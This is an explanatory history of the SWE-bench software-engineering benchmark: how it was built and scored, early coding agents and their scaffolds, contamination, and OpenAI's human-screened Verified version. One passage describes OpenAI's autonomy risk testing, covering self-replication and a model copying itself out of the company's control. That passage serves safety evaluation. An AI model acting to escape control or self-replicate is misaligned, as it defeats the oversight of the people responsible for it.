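# How SWE-bench went from an academic benchmark to a target for AI developers

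## What SWE-bench asks a model to do, and how it was built (2023)

SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a common scoring rule, that researchers use to compare how well AI systems do software engineering. It tests language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, including computer code, and write new text on request. Each problem comes from the history of a real software project. The model receives the project's code and a description of something wrong or missing, and has to write a change that fixes the problem. Researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago published SWE-bench in October 2023, when the best model they tried solved fewer than 5% of the problems. OpenAI released a version screened by people the following year, and AI companies began to quote the score when they launched new models. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew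 its support for the version it had helped to make.

Many open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, keep that code on the website GitHub in a collection of files called a *repository*. A user who finds a bug or wants a new feature posts an *issue* on the project's page. A developer with a solution opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review and may merge. The change itself is a *patch*, a file stating which lines to add and which to remove. Well-run projects also keep *tests*, short programs that run a piece of the code and check the result, and a developer who fixes a bug will often add a test for it in the same pull request. SWE-bench depends on these added tests, because each was written by someone who understood the problem and a computer can run it on anyone's answer.

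*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented its benchmark as a response to tests that had become too easy for models. The usual measure of coding ability at the time was HumanEval, a 2021 set of programming problems, most of which are self-contained and can be solved in a few lines of code. Doing well on them shows that a model can write a short function from a description, which is a small part of what programmers do. Fixing a bug in a large project may mean searching thousands of files, working out how functions in different files depend on one another, or spotting one small error in convoluted code. *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, an article in Communications of the ACM by someone who works on AI products for programmers, described SWE-bench as the set on which researchers were trying to raise scores, a role HumanEval had held just a couple of years before.

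### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues wanted many hard problems whose solutions were easy to check, so they wrote software to collect them. They started with the hundred most downloaded packages, as of August 2023, on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages. They chose popular projects because these tend to be better maintained, with clearer rules for contributors and more tests. They then found each package's GitHub repository and checked that its licence allowed free use. The finished benchmark draws on 12 projects, including Django (a framework for building websites), matplotlib (charts), scikit-learn (machine learning) and SymPy (algebra). These projects supplied 93,139 pull requests, which most summaries round to "about 90,000".

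The next stage filtered these pull requests without running any code. It kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's test files. To find resolved issues, the software searched each pull request's text for phrases such as "fixes #24". To find contributed tests, it searched the paths of edited files for words such as "test". This left 11,407 candidates, about 12% of the total.

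SWE-bench split each candidate's merged change in two. Changes to test files became the hidden tests, and the rest became the *gold patch*, the human-written reference solution. The issue's title and description became the problem statement, which left out discussion from after work on the fix began because it might reveal the solution.

In the last stage, the researchers installed each candidate's code as it stood before the fix, added the new tests, and ran them before and after applying the gold patch. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the patch and passed after it. They threw out tasks that would not install or run. They also threw out tasks whose tests called a function or class that the gold patch had introduced, because an outsider could not guess the name the original developer had picked. One candidate in five survived, leaving 2,294 *task instances*, roughly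 2.5% of the pull requests they started with.

Jimenez and colleagues described this procedure as needing minimal human intervention. That is fair for the filtering but less so for the installation. Old versions of a project need old versions of other packages, so the researchers worked out a suitable environment by hand for every release version of every project.

The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files, not counting tests. The average gold patch changes 33 lines, but a few very large patches raise that average. The median gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function. More than half the tasks come from two projects, Django (850) and SymPy (386), while the small web framework Flask has 11. Familiarity with Django therefore raises a model's overall score considerably. Because every task required a merged fix with a test,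 the benchmark excludes issues that maintainers argued over and abandoned, as well as issues that someone fixed without writing a test.

### The scoring rule, and one task from issue to verdict

A model's patch resolves a task if it meets all of these conditions:

- The patch applies to the codebase, meaning that the lines it proposes to change are where it places them.
- Every *fail-to-pass* test passes. These are the tests that failed before the gold patch and passed after it, and they check that the issue is gone.
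- Every *pass-to-pass* test passes. These passed both before and after the gold patch, and they check that nothing else has broken.

A patch that passes nine of ten required tests gets no partial credit and scores zero, the same as an empty patch. A test that produces no result counts as a failure. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The model's patch need not resemble the gold patch, so long as the tests pass. If a patch does not apply, the *evaluation harness* (the software that applies patches and runs the tests) tries only once to repair its formatting. The headline figure, the *resolve rate*, is the percentage of tasks that a model resolves.

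The model never sees the tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced the human-screened version, includes a short task that illustrates the whole process. SymPy's `kernS` function reads a formula typed as text and tries to stop SymPy from multiplying out the brackets, so that `2*(x + y)` does not turn into `2*x + 2*y`. A user reported that the function crashed on the formula `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue consists of a title, the few lines of code that trigger the crash, and the error message, which showed that Python had tried to use a variable named `kern` before it had a value.

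The cause is fairly easy to find in an older copy of the SymPy code. To protect brackets, the function marks each place where a multiplication or minus sign stands directly before an opening bracket. If it has marked any, it creates a placeholder name, stores it in `kern` and inserts it at the marks. The formula `(2*x)/(x-1)` has no such place, because its second opening bracket follows a division sign, so the function never creates `kern`. A later line still checks whether the formula contains `kern`, and the program crashes.

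A model has to find this function in a project that averages 1,666 files across its SWE-bench tasks. The fix is a tiny change that runs the check only when `kern` exists. This is enough because the function already sets the result, a variable called `hit`, to "false" at its start. More recent SymPy code does this and adds a branch that sets `hit` to "false" again when there is nothing to look for.

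The harness then adds the hidden test, which requires that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equal `2*x/(x-1)`. This test crashes on the old code and passes on the repaired code. If the tests that used to pass still do, the task counts as resolved. If a model had instead stopped the crash by deleting the placeholder step, the new formula would come out right, but `2*(x + y)` would lose its brackets again, any existing test of that behaviour would fail, and the model would get no credit. The software developers OpenAI hired to review tasks gave this one the best possible marks for the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the test. Many other tasks did much worse, which is why there is now a screened version of the benchmark.

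Two examples from the original paper show what the tests can catch and what they can miss. In one, the documentation tool Sphinx formatted a heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model edited the correct function but made it behave as though the setting were always on, and a test run with the setting off exposed the mistake. In the other, scikit-learn crashed when a user supplied true-or-false values where it expected numbers. Anthropic's Claude 2 wrote a new helper function to convert them, although the codebase already had an option for this, which the gold patch switched on. The tests passed, so the task counted as resolved. Jimenez and colleagues cautioned that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable code, since models' solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones.

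### The first scores

In the 2023 experiments, each model had one attempt and could not interact with the code. It received a single prompt containing instructions, the issue, some of the project's files and an example of a correctly formatted patch, and had to reply with a patch.

No model could take in a whole codebase, so somebody had to choose which files to include. The amount of text a model can handle at once is its context window, which engineers measure in *tokens*, words or pieces of words. Claude 2 could handle 100,000 tokens and the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the main experiments about 33,000, far too little for 438,000 lines of code. SWE-bench used two methods to choose files. The realistic one used BM25, a long-established search formula, to rank files by the words they shared with the issue, then added the top-ranked files to the prompt until it was full. The other, called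 "oracle" retrieval, supplied exactly the files that the gold patch edits. An engineer starting on an issue would not know which files those were, so the oracle result shows roughly what a model could do if someone else had already found them.

| Model | Resolved, BM25 files | Resolved, "oracle" files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 4.80% |
| SWE-Llama 13b | 0.70% | 3.97% |
| SWE-Llama 7b | 0.70% | 3.01% |
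| GPT-4 (random 25% of tasks) | 0.00% | 1.74% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 0.52% |

The paper also introduces its own model, SWE-Llama, in two sizes. Claude 2 resolved about 45 of the 2,294 tasks with BM25 and 110 with the oracle files. GPT-4 cost too much to run on every task, so its figures come from 574 tasks, of which it resolved ten with the oracle files. A difference of a few tasks would change its percentage noticeably, so its place in the table is weak evidence of how it compares with the other models. A revised version of the paper adds a newer Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, which resolved 3.79% of tasks with BM25.

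Poor file selection explains part of these results. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, BM25 found all the files that needed editing in about 40% of tasks and none of them in almost half. Raising the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens increased the average share of the right files in the prompt from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's score fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. The longer prompts also contained far more irrelevant code, and the models failed to pick out the lines that mattered. In a further experiment, the prompt showed only the parts of the oracle files that the gold patch changes, with 15 lines of margin on each side. Claude 2 still scored only 5.9%.

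Fewer than half of Claude 2's patches in the BM25 setting could be applied to the code, and the rest scored zero without being tested. Claude 2 did worse when asked for complete rewritten files instead of patches (2.2% against 4.8% with the oracle files). Of 1,078 Claude 2 patches tested in the oracle setting, 110 resolved the task and another 26 fixed the issue but broke something else. In 907 cases, the patch did not make a single fail-to-pass test succeed, and 436 of those patches also broke code that had worked before.

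A human programmer would have noticed most of these failures within minutes by running the program. The models in the experiment could not run the project's existing tests and try again, reproduce the bug, open a file that BM25 had missed, or search for other places that used a function. Jimenez and colleagues noted that it could help to let a model run its fix against existing tests and decide whether to keep editing. They described their own method as the simplest baseline and invited others to try *agents*, language models that work in steps, issuing commands and reading the results. Some of the same researchers did so a few months later with a system called SWE-agent. The score of 1.96% therefore measured Claude 2 inside a restrictive procedure, and some of the later rise would come from lifting the restrictions, without any change to the model.

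### A test that its authors meant people to work towards

Jimenez and colleagues wrote that the field needed benchmarks to help shape the future development of language models, and they intended SWE-bench to do this as well as measure models' abilities. They described progress on it as a step towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". They also hoped it might serve as a controlled setting for studying safety, for instance what happens when a coding agent acts on a misreading of a person's intentions. The SWE-bench website lists the paper as appearing at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

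The low first scores suited this purpose because they left plenty of room for improvement. Ofir Press, who co-wrote the SWE-bench paper, later wrote a guide to building benchmarks. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 cites the guide as an example of the common advice to make launch scores as low as possible, and disagrees with that advice. The blogger argues that a designer should ask what would raise the score, because developers will look for the simplest ways to do it and eventually find them. The objection is a good one, and the 2023 results already suggested that SWE-bench scores could be raised by choosing the files better and letting the model run the code before it commits to a patch. Both changes would plausibly make a coding tool more useful, but neither requires a better understanding of software.

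SWE-bench also came with 225 development tasks from six other projects, so that people could adjust their systems without using the real test, and a training set of 19,000 issues paired with the pull requests that resolved them. The training set came from a further 37 Python projects, none of which appears in the test. It could be much larger than the test because its pull requests did not have to contribute tests. Models could therefore learn by imitating its examples, but there was no guaranteed way to check a new answer by running it.

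SWE-Llama was the first model trained on this dataset. It was based on CodeLlama, a freely available model that could accept long inputs but typically returned placeholder text or unrelated code when asked to edit a repository. SWE-Llama was trained to produce the gold patch from the issue and the relevant files. About 10,000 examples remained after the longest were removed, and training the larger version took 47 hours on eight graphics processors, a modest amount of computing. It resolved 3.97% of issues with the oracle files, close to Claude 2's rate, but only 0.70% with BM25 files, a much steeper fall than Claude 2's. The SWE-bench paper suggests that the cause was the training data, which included only files that needed editing. The model may therefore have learned to edit every file it was given, while most of the files BM25 supplied needed no change.

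All of SWE-bench's issues and fixes were on GitHub before the benchmark existed, and companies train language models on text from the public internet, so a model's training data may include test problems or their solutions. This is called *contamination*. A contaminated model may reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out, and its score will then overstate its ability. Jimenez and colleagues' main protection was that anyone could rerun the collection procedure on newer pull requests and test a model only on issues from after its training. Others have since shown that this is practical. *SWE rebench V2*, a later dataset that also lists fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, has tasks dated up to October 2025 in 20 programming languages. But the best-known scores still come from the original tasks. The version that OpenAI released in 2024 is a selection from the same 2,294.

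The SWE-bench paper also tests directly for contamination by comparing results on tasks from before and after the start of 2023. Models that had memorized fixes should do worse on recent tasks, which were less likely to be in their training data. Given the oracle files, Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. SWE-Llama 13b scored almost the same on both, and the smaller SWE-Llama and ChatGPT-3.5 did slightly better on the newer tasks. Only GPT-4 dropped markedly, from 1.96% to zero. The paper treats these results as largely reassuring.

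The comparison between older and newer tasks could not have shown much either way. The paper counts 244 tasks from 2023, so Claude 2's figure for that period rests on ten or eleven solved tasks. Chance could easily move that count by three, which is more than one percentage point and larger than the gap between the two periods. GPT-4 was tested on a quarter of the benchmark, including 61 tasks from 2023. At its rate on earlier tasks, it would have solved about one of them, so solving none is unremarkable.

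The low scores are better evidence that the models had not memorised the fixes. A model that had memorised them would be unlikely to fail 95% of the tasks when given the right files. Press (2026) was still making this argument in June 2026, in reply to critics who held that benchmarks built from public data are invalid because models have trained on the answers. The argument is persuasive for the models of 2023, but not for later ones, which had more of GitHub in their training data and could have trained on the benchmark itself after it became public in October 2023. By August 2024, OpenAI considered it likely that large models had some contamination on these tasks.

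## The first agents built for the benchmark (early to mid 2024)

The models tested in 2023 had one attempt at each task and could not run any code. In the spring of 2024 several groups lifted both restrictions, and by August the top score on the full benchmark had risen from under 4% to 20%. Much of the gain came from new *scaffolds*, the software around a model that supplies its tools and prompts, sets the order of work and selects which answer to submit.

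### A leaderboard and a cheaper test

The SWE-bench website has a public leaderboard that ranks systems by resolve rate. Start-ups with secret products could compete there with university groups that released their code, on the same tasks and under the same scoring rule. Entering was expensive because an agent calls its model many times on each task. *AutoCodeRover* (Zhang and Fan, 2024) reports that SWE-agent, one of the first agents, cost an average of $2.46 a task. At that price, running all 2,294 tasks costs about $5,600.

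In March 2024 the SWE-bench team released *SWE-bench Lite*, a selection of 300 tasks, and recommended it to anyone short of computing power. A Lite run with the same agent cost about $750. Lite excludes tasks whose issue had fewer than 40 words, contained images or outside links, or referred to other issues, pull requests or particular versions of the code. It also excludes tasks whose gold patch touched more than one file, created or removed a file, or changed code in more than three places, and tasks whose tests checked error messages. The 300 tasks are a sample of those that remained, and another 23 are for development.

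According to the website, the selection for Lite preserved the original's range of difficulty, but OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that it had made the benchmark easier. SWE-agent's results support OpenAI's view, since it solved 18% of Lite and 12.5% of the full set with the same model. Lite and full scores are therefore not directly comparable. On 5 August 2024, the top scores were 43% on Lite and 20% on the full benchmark.

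### Devin's 13.86%

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent with its own command line, code editor and web browser. The launch post, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, gave a single benchmark result, 13.86% on SWE-bench, and compared it with the previous best of 1.96%.

Three days later, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) described the test conditions. Devin attempted 570 tasks, a random quarter of the test set, and solved 79. Given the sample size, its success rate on the whole benchmark could plausibly be from 11% to 17%. For each task, Devin received the issue, a copy of the repository and a standard prompt, then worked without human help for up to 45 minutes. Cognition had installed the required Python packages beforehand. When Devin finished, Cognition restored any test files Devin had altered, extracted the other changes as a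 patch and ran the hidden tests.

An agent with a browser might look up the fix on GitHub, so Cognition removed all later versions of the code from Devin's copy, cut the copy's link to GitHub, and checked the successful runs by hand for signs of copying. In its report, Cognition acknowledged that Devin's underlying models, which it did not name, had trained on data from these popular repositories, but noted that the same was true of the models Devin was compared with.

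In one of Devin's 79 successes, a scikit-learn issue proposed a line of code that used a variable before it was defined. Devin copied the line, added the issue's example to the project's tests, ran them, read the error and corrected the line. The 2023 procedure didn't allow such revisions, so Claude 2 would have had to submit its first version. Almost three-quarters of Devin's successes took more than ten minutes, which Cognition took as a sign that repeated attempts helped. When asked to add an option to every dataset loader in scikit-learn, Devin missed two of them and got no credit.

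Cognition's launch post compared its agent with two baselines, 1.96% and 4.80%, both of which Claude 2 had scored in 2023 by answering in a single reply. Cognition acknowledged that neither was strictly comparable and used the higher one in its chart. Nobody outside the company could tell how much of the difference came from a newer model and how much from letting the model work on the code for most of an hour.

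Cognition also ran Devin on 100 tasks with access to the normally hidden tests, and it solved 23. One of the newly solved tasks required an error message whose exact wording did not appear in the issue. Cognition concluded that a perfect score was impossible without seeing the tests. Five months later, OpenAI released a version of the benchmark screened for such faults.

The announcement drew a lot of attention for such a young company. Bloomberg's launch-day story, excerpted in Slashdot's *Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them*, described a two-month-old corporation with ten employees and $21 million in funding. By the end of the month, Fortune (2024) was citing Cognition as possible evidence of an AI bubble, since it had no real revenue and was reportedly seeking a valuation of $2 billion, up from $350 million earlier in the year. Clark, in *Six-Month-Old AI Coding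 Startup Valued at $2 Billion by Founders Fund*, later reported that Cognition had secured a $175 million investment at that valuation, and remarked that the company had appeared to flub its launch. Investors had also seen demonstration videos, so it is unclear how much the benchmark score influenced them.

Some readers misunderstood what the score measured. *On Devin*, a long commentary on the launch, took 13.8% to be the share of paid jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that Devin could complete. Cognition had mentioned Upwork separately, with a video but no success rate. Carl Brown, a software developer, later disputed that video. According to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*, Brown did the job in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours and failed.

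### SWE-agent and its interface

SWE-agent, an open-source agent, appeared within weeks of Devin. Its developers at Princeton included John Yang and Carlos Jimenez, who had led the work on SWE-bench, so the benchmark's creators were now also competing on it. *Coding Agents Proliferate*, a newsletter article on the open-source responses to Devin, compared SWE-agent's SWE-bench score of 12.3% with Devin's 13.9%. The later SWE-agent paper reported a slightly higher score for SWE-agent.

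Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) observed in *SWE-agent* that programmers prefer editors that colour the code, flag mistakes and jump between files to bare text commands. Those editors suit people, who can easily skim past irrelevant text. A language model has to process every word it receives, and distracting text can make its answers worse. Yang and colleagues therefore designed a small set of commands and replies for a model, which they called an *agent-computer interface*.

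SWE-agent starts each run by giving the model instructions, a list of commands, a worked example of a solved task, and the issue. The model writes a short *thought* about what to do next, followed by one *command*. SWE-agent executes the command on a private copy of the codebase and sends back the result, called the *observation*. The model reads it and writes another thought and command, repeating this until it issues `submit`, which turns its edits into a patch. If a run's model costs reach $4, SWE-agent submits whatever edits exist.

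In one run on SymPy, for example, the model had a 3,093-line file open. It wrote that the code needed to check that all the powers were the same, and gave a command to replace lines 404 to 407. The reply showed that part of the file with the new lines in place.

Ordinary Linux commands remained available, but SWE-agent added its own for the work that models did badly with them:

- For searching, `find_file` looks for file names, while `search_dir` and `search_file` look for text in a directory or a single file. They return a compact list. If there are more than 50 matches, the model gets none of them and a suggestion to search for something more specific.
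- The file viewer displays 100 lines at a time, numbered, with a count of the lines above and below. The model can scroll or jump to a line.
- The `edit` command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. Before accepting the change, SWE-agent runs a *linter*, a program that spots mistakes such as bad indentation or an undefined name without running the code. If the edit has introduced one, SWE-agent cancels it and shows the model the error, the rejected version and the original.
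- To save space in the context window, SWE-agent keeps only the last five observations in full and shrinks each older one to a single line.

With GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, SWE-agent solved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%. This was more than three times the best earlier result on the full benchmark, the 3.79% that Claude 3 Opus had achieved with retrieved files. GPT-4 Turbo had solved only 1.31% in that setting, so the new scaffold raised its score more than ninefold. Claude 3 Opus also improved with SWE-agent, to 10.46%, although the designers had developed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo. Zhang and Fan also compared SWE-agent with Devin on the 570 tasks that Cognition had used. SWE-agent, which was free software from a university, solved 77 of them, two fewer than Devin, the product that had just made headlines.

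In most successful runs (156), the model's first three commands created a file, filled it with code to reproduce the bug, and ran it. The model then searched for the cause and alternated between editing code and running it. The median successful run took 12 steps and cost $1.21, while failures averaged 21 steps and $2.52. Yang and colleagues inferred that a bigger budget would not help much, since a model that had started badly rarely recovered. Just over half of all runs still included at least one rejected edit, and after one rejection the chance of eventually making a successful edit fell from 90.5% to 57.2%. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, classified about half of the unsolved Lite tasks as ending in a fix that was wrong or too narrow. Its labels matched the researchers' own 87% of the time.

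### Which parts of the interface mattered

Yang and colleagues ran an *ablation*, removing or changing one part at a time and rerunning GPT-4 Turbo on Lite to find out what each part contributed.

| Version of the scaffold | Lite tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent, complete | 18.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history kept | 15.0% |
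| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Plain Linux shell, with worked example | 11.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Plain Linux shell, no worked example | 7.3% |

The plain shell is the most informative row. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 2.7% on Lite when it received retrieved files and replied once. An ordinary command line and a worked example raised that to 11.0%, and the special interface added seven more points. More of the gain therefore came from letting the model look through files and run commands than from the special interface. Yang and colleagues put the interface's benefit at 10.7 points in the paper's introduction, but that figure matches the gap between the complete SWE-agent and a shell without the worked example. Seven points is the fairer figure because both setups include the example.

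Of the individual parts, the edit command made the biggest difference. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use a terse Linux tool that changes text without showing the result, and it often introduced errors without detecting them. Surprisingly, one-at-a-time search, which copies the "find next" function of ordinary editors, did worse than having no special search commands. The model would step through every match until it used up its budget or context window, whereas people stop when they get bored or see what they want.

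The smaller differences are less reliable. Three points on Lite is nine tasks, and although SWE-agent's average score varied little over six runs, which tasks it solved changed considerably from run to run. These findings are also about GPT-4 Turbo, which needed a good deal of help. Stronger models later needed much less, as the same group's far simpler mini-SWE-agent showed in 2025.

### Tuning without looking at the test

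An interface adjusted by trial and error on a benchmark may fit that benchmark's quirks, a failure known as *overfitting*. Yang and colleagues did adjust theirs on SWE-bench, but they used its development tasks. They watched the agent work on hand-picked examples and changed whatever caused it problems. They then tried combinations of viewer size, history length and randomness in the model's output on 37 development tasks. GPT-4 Turbo's average score ranged from 8.7% to 15.1%, and they kept the settings that did best. Trimming the history scored one point higher than keeping all of it. That is less than half a task out of 37, so they had little evidence for trimming until the Lite experiment supported it.

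Jimenez and colleagues had set aside development tasks from projects that don't appear in the test, such as the weather-and-solar library pvlib and the SQL checker sqlfluff. Tuning SWE-agent on these tasks therefore couldn't fit it to particular test problems, such as those from Django. This makes 12.47% a reasonable estimate of how the system would do on unseen tasks of the same kind. It is a much weaker guide to other kinds of tasks, because the development and test tasks share a language, source, collection procedure and scoring rule. SWE-agent also solved 87.7% of the Python problems in HumanEvalFix, a set of short debugging exercises, but those are far easier than repairing a large project.

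Careful tuning also cannot correct for a model that has memorised fixes during training. Yang and colleagues checked for memorisation by grouping Lite tasks by year and found no clear pattern. GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent solved 23% of the 2023 tasks and 17% of those from before 2020. Memorising old fixes would produce the opposite result, though there were only 30 tasks from 2023.

Others were less careful about the split. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which introduced a companion benchmark with visual tasks, observed that developers had often refined their systems on the test tasks, and urged them to use the development set instead. A team that tries twenty versions of a prompt on Lite and reports the best score has partly selected for luck. The score can rise even if the system gets no better at solving new issues, and readers can't tell from a leaderboard entry whether this has happened.

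### AutoCodeRover and Agentless

SWE-agent treated a project as files full of text. Zhang and Fan, at the National University of Singapore, thought this ignored what software engineers already knew about programs. Their agent, AutoCodeRover, first parses the code into a *syntax tree*, which shows how the program's functions and classes (groups of related functions and data) are nested. The model can then ask for a class by name, or a function within a class. When it asks for a class, it gets an outline instead of the full text, which may be very long.

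AutoCodeRover searched the code in rounds. In an example from Django, the task was to include the offending value in the error for an invalid choice. The model first looked up the two classes that seemed relevant and a function named `clean` in each. One class had no `clean`, but its outline listed `to_python` and `validate`, so the model looked those up next. It found that `to_python` raised the error and passed that location to a second model call, which wrote the patch. If a patch did not fit the code, AutoCodeRover had the model write another, up to three times.

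AutoCodeRover, using GPT-4, performed about as well as SWE-agent. It solved 19.0% of Lite against SWE-agent's 18.0%, a lead of three tasks, and 12.42% of the full benchmark against 12.47%, a deficit of one. It was also much cheaper, at $0.43 per Lite task compared with $2.51. Both agents solved the same 31 Lite tasks, but AutoCodeRover solved 26 that SWE-agent did not, and SWE-agent solved 23 that AutoCodeRover did not. Together they solved 80 tasks, or about 27% of Lite. AutoCodeRover reached 26% by itself when counting every task it solved in at least one of three attempts.

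Zhang and Fan also read the passing patches from those three attempts, which covered 78 tasks, and compared them with the developers' own fixes. Neither Cognition nor Yang and colleagues had reported doing this. For 51 tasks, at least one patch did the same thing as the developers' fix, so by this stricter standard the three attempts solved 17% of Lite. The patches for the other 27 tasks passed the tests but were wrong, usually because they changed the right function in the wrong way.

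In July came a more direct challenge. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the task needed an agent at all. They argued that a model free to choose its next action can wander, misuse its tools and build on an early mistake for thirty or forty steps, after which nobody can easily tell what went wrong. Agentless makes the model follow a fixed sequence instead:

1. *Locate.* The model sees the issue and a tree of the project's file names, and picks suspicious files. A separate search by similarity of meaning adds others. The model then reads outlines of the top three files, picks classes and functions, and narrows these down to the places to edit. It does this last step four times, giving four sets of places.
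2. *Repair.* For each set, the model writes ten patches, so there are 40 candidates.
3. *Validate.* The model writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. Agentless runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that do not show the bug, and keeps the most common of the rest. It runs the project's existing tests and the new one on all 40 patches, removes the worse performers, and submits the patch that occurs most often among the survivors.

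In the October 2024 revision of the Agentless paper, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o, at $0.70 a task. SWE-agent solved 18.3% with the same model, at $2.53 a task. No other open-source system in the comparison did better, and OpenAI adopted Agentless to show what its models could do on the benchmark.

In its last stage, Agentless chose one of 40 patches for each task. When it chose by majority vote alone, it solved 77 tasks. Running the existing tests raised this to 81, and adding tests the model wrote to reproduce the bug raised it to 96. For 126 tasks, at least one of the 40 patches passed SWE-bench's tests, so perfect selection would have scored 42%. This gave developers a new way to raise the score without making the model better at fixing bugs. They could have it generate many patches and improve how they picked the right one. The benchmark still counted one submission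 per task, and the resolve rate didn't show how many patches had been generated for each.

Xia and colleagues made a good case against needless autonomy, but their results do not show that agents were pointless. Eight closed-source systems ranked above Agentless on Lite, and the paper describes all eight as agents. They did better than Agentless on issues that gave no clue to the bug's location, where an agent's freedom to search should help. Around half of Lite's issues name the file that needs editing, which favours a simple method of locating bugs. Like the agents, and unlike the 2023 models, Agentless runs code and uses the results, but a programmer decided in advance when it would do so.

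Xia and colleagues also examined the Lite tasks and found that 4.3% of the issues contained the exact fix, another 10% had too little information to solve the problem, and a further 5% contained a misleading solution. They removed these tasks, and the ranking on the remaining 249 stayed roughly the same.

### One model, from 2.7% to 28.3%

In mid-2024, the systems listed under GPT-4 on the Lite leaderboard had widely different scores. GPT-4 solved 8 of the 300 tasks when it was given retrieved files and allowed one reply. It solved 54 with SWE-agent and 57 with AutoCodeRover. A commercial system called OpenCSG StarShip solved 71, and the closed-source agent CodeR solved 85, or 28.3%. CodeR cost $3.34 a task, about 25 times as much as the one-reply method, and the systems did not all use the same release of GPT-4, but neither difference comes close to explaining the tenfold increase.

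Changing the model while keeping the scaffold had a much smaller effect. SWE-agent scored 18.0% with GPT-4, 18.3% with GPT-4o and 23.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's new model that summer. That was a gain of five points, compared with the twenty-five a team could hope for from rebuilding its scaffold. Most entrants could change only the scaffold, since training a model of GPT-4's class was far beyond the means of a university laboratory or a ten-person start-up. By the time of Xia and colleagues' comparison, the field included Amazon, IBM, Alibaba and ByteDance as well as many start-ups. Most of the closed-source entrants released their patches but no record of the steps that led to them, so rivals could see that a method had worked but could not learn or check how.

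OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge whether its models could act on their own to a dangerous degree. A developer who had tested GPT-4 only with the early scaffold would have put its ability at a tenth of what outsiders later got from it. The software around a model could improve while the model stayed the same, so OpenAI's policy called for testing to continue during and after training.

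## How human screening produced SWE-bench Verified (August 2024)

OpenAI's interest in whether a model could fix problems in Django's code came from a policy it adopted in December 2023. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) explains how the company planned to monitor its models for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. A Preparedness team tested models in four areas: cybersecurity; persuasion; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and *model autonomy*, the ability to carry out a series of actions without human direction. OpenAI then rated each model low, medium, high or critical in each area.

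Autonomy was on the list because a model that can act alone could run a fraud on a large scale and adapt to attempts to stop it. A model would also need autonomy to copy itself out of the company's control or to improve itself. A model could reach the medium level by completing varied chains of actions and acquiring resources, for example by renting a cloud server. It could also reach that level by using ordinary software, with a basic scaffold, to carry out "well-specified coding tasks" in a small or purpose-built repository. SWE-bench was relevant to the second route, although its repositories were real and far larger than the definition required.

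A medium rating would not have blocked a model's release, since OpenAI could release any model rated medium or below with safeguards in place. The rating mattered more as a warning, because OpenAI wanted to forecast risks early enough to prepare for them. To reach the next level, a model had to be able to do open-ended machine-learning work on a company's own production code.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report from August 2024, rates GPT-4o low on autonomy, below medium, based on several tests. The model did not finish a task in any of 100 trials related to self-replication, such as setting up another language model on a rented server. It also failed all ten trials of a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. It solved 19% of 477 tasks from the screened version of SWE-bench, which OpenAI had not yet announced.

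Impossible tasks in a benchmark make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. This may not affect a ranking, since every model loses the same points, but it matters to a safety team that needs to know what a model can actually do. The Preparedness team concluded that SWE-bench systematically underestimated models' abilities.

### A warning message that no one could guess

OpenAI illustrated the problem with a task from scikit-learn. `TfidfVectorizer`, a tool that turns documents into numbers according to the words they contain, accepted an option called `copy`. A user noticed that one of its functions ignored the option and always behaved as if it were off. In the issue, the user pointed to the two relevant lines of code and asked whether they had missed something.

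A programmer could reasonably make the option work, remove it, or reply that the behaviour was intended. The maintainers chose to leave it without effect and warn anyone who used it. Their test, which became the hidden test in SWE-bench, required a specific type of warning with exact wording, beginning "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22" and going on to say that support would end in version 0.24. A model that made `copy` work instead would fail. The model never sees the pull request discussion in which the maintainers settled on this wording.

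The original filters had let this task through because they screened for function names that nobody could guess, but not for such messages. SWE-bench Lite was supposed to exclude tests of error messages, but Xia and colleagues found some when they read its 300 tasks in mid-2024. They also found issues that proposed two solutions when the tests accepted only one. OpenAI described their study as concurrent with its own.

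### How the screening worked

OpenAI hired 93 software developers with experience in Python. They did not have to know the projects beforehand, but OpenAI gave them time to study each one. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* show what it asked of them. The whole procedure ran as follows:

1. OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 tasks themselves, with great care, and used these as an entrance test. Developers had to pass it before they could take part, and received detailed feedback on their answers.
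2. OpenAI drew 1,699 of the 2,294 tasks at random and gave each to three developers, who worked separately.
3. The developers read the issue without following its links or looking at the later discussion, and judged whether an engineer could make a meaningful attempt from that text alone.
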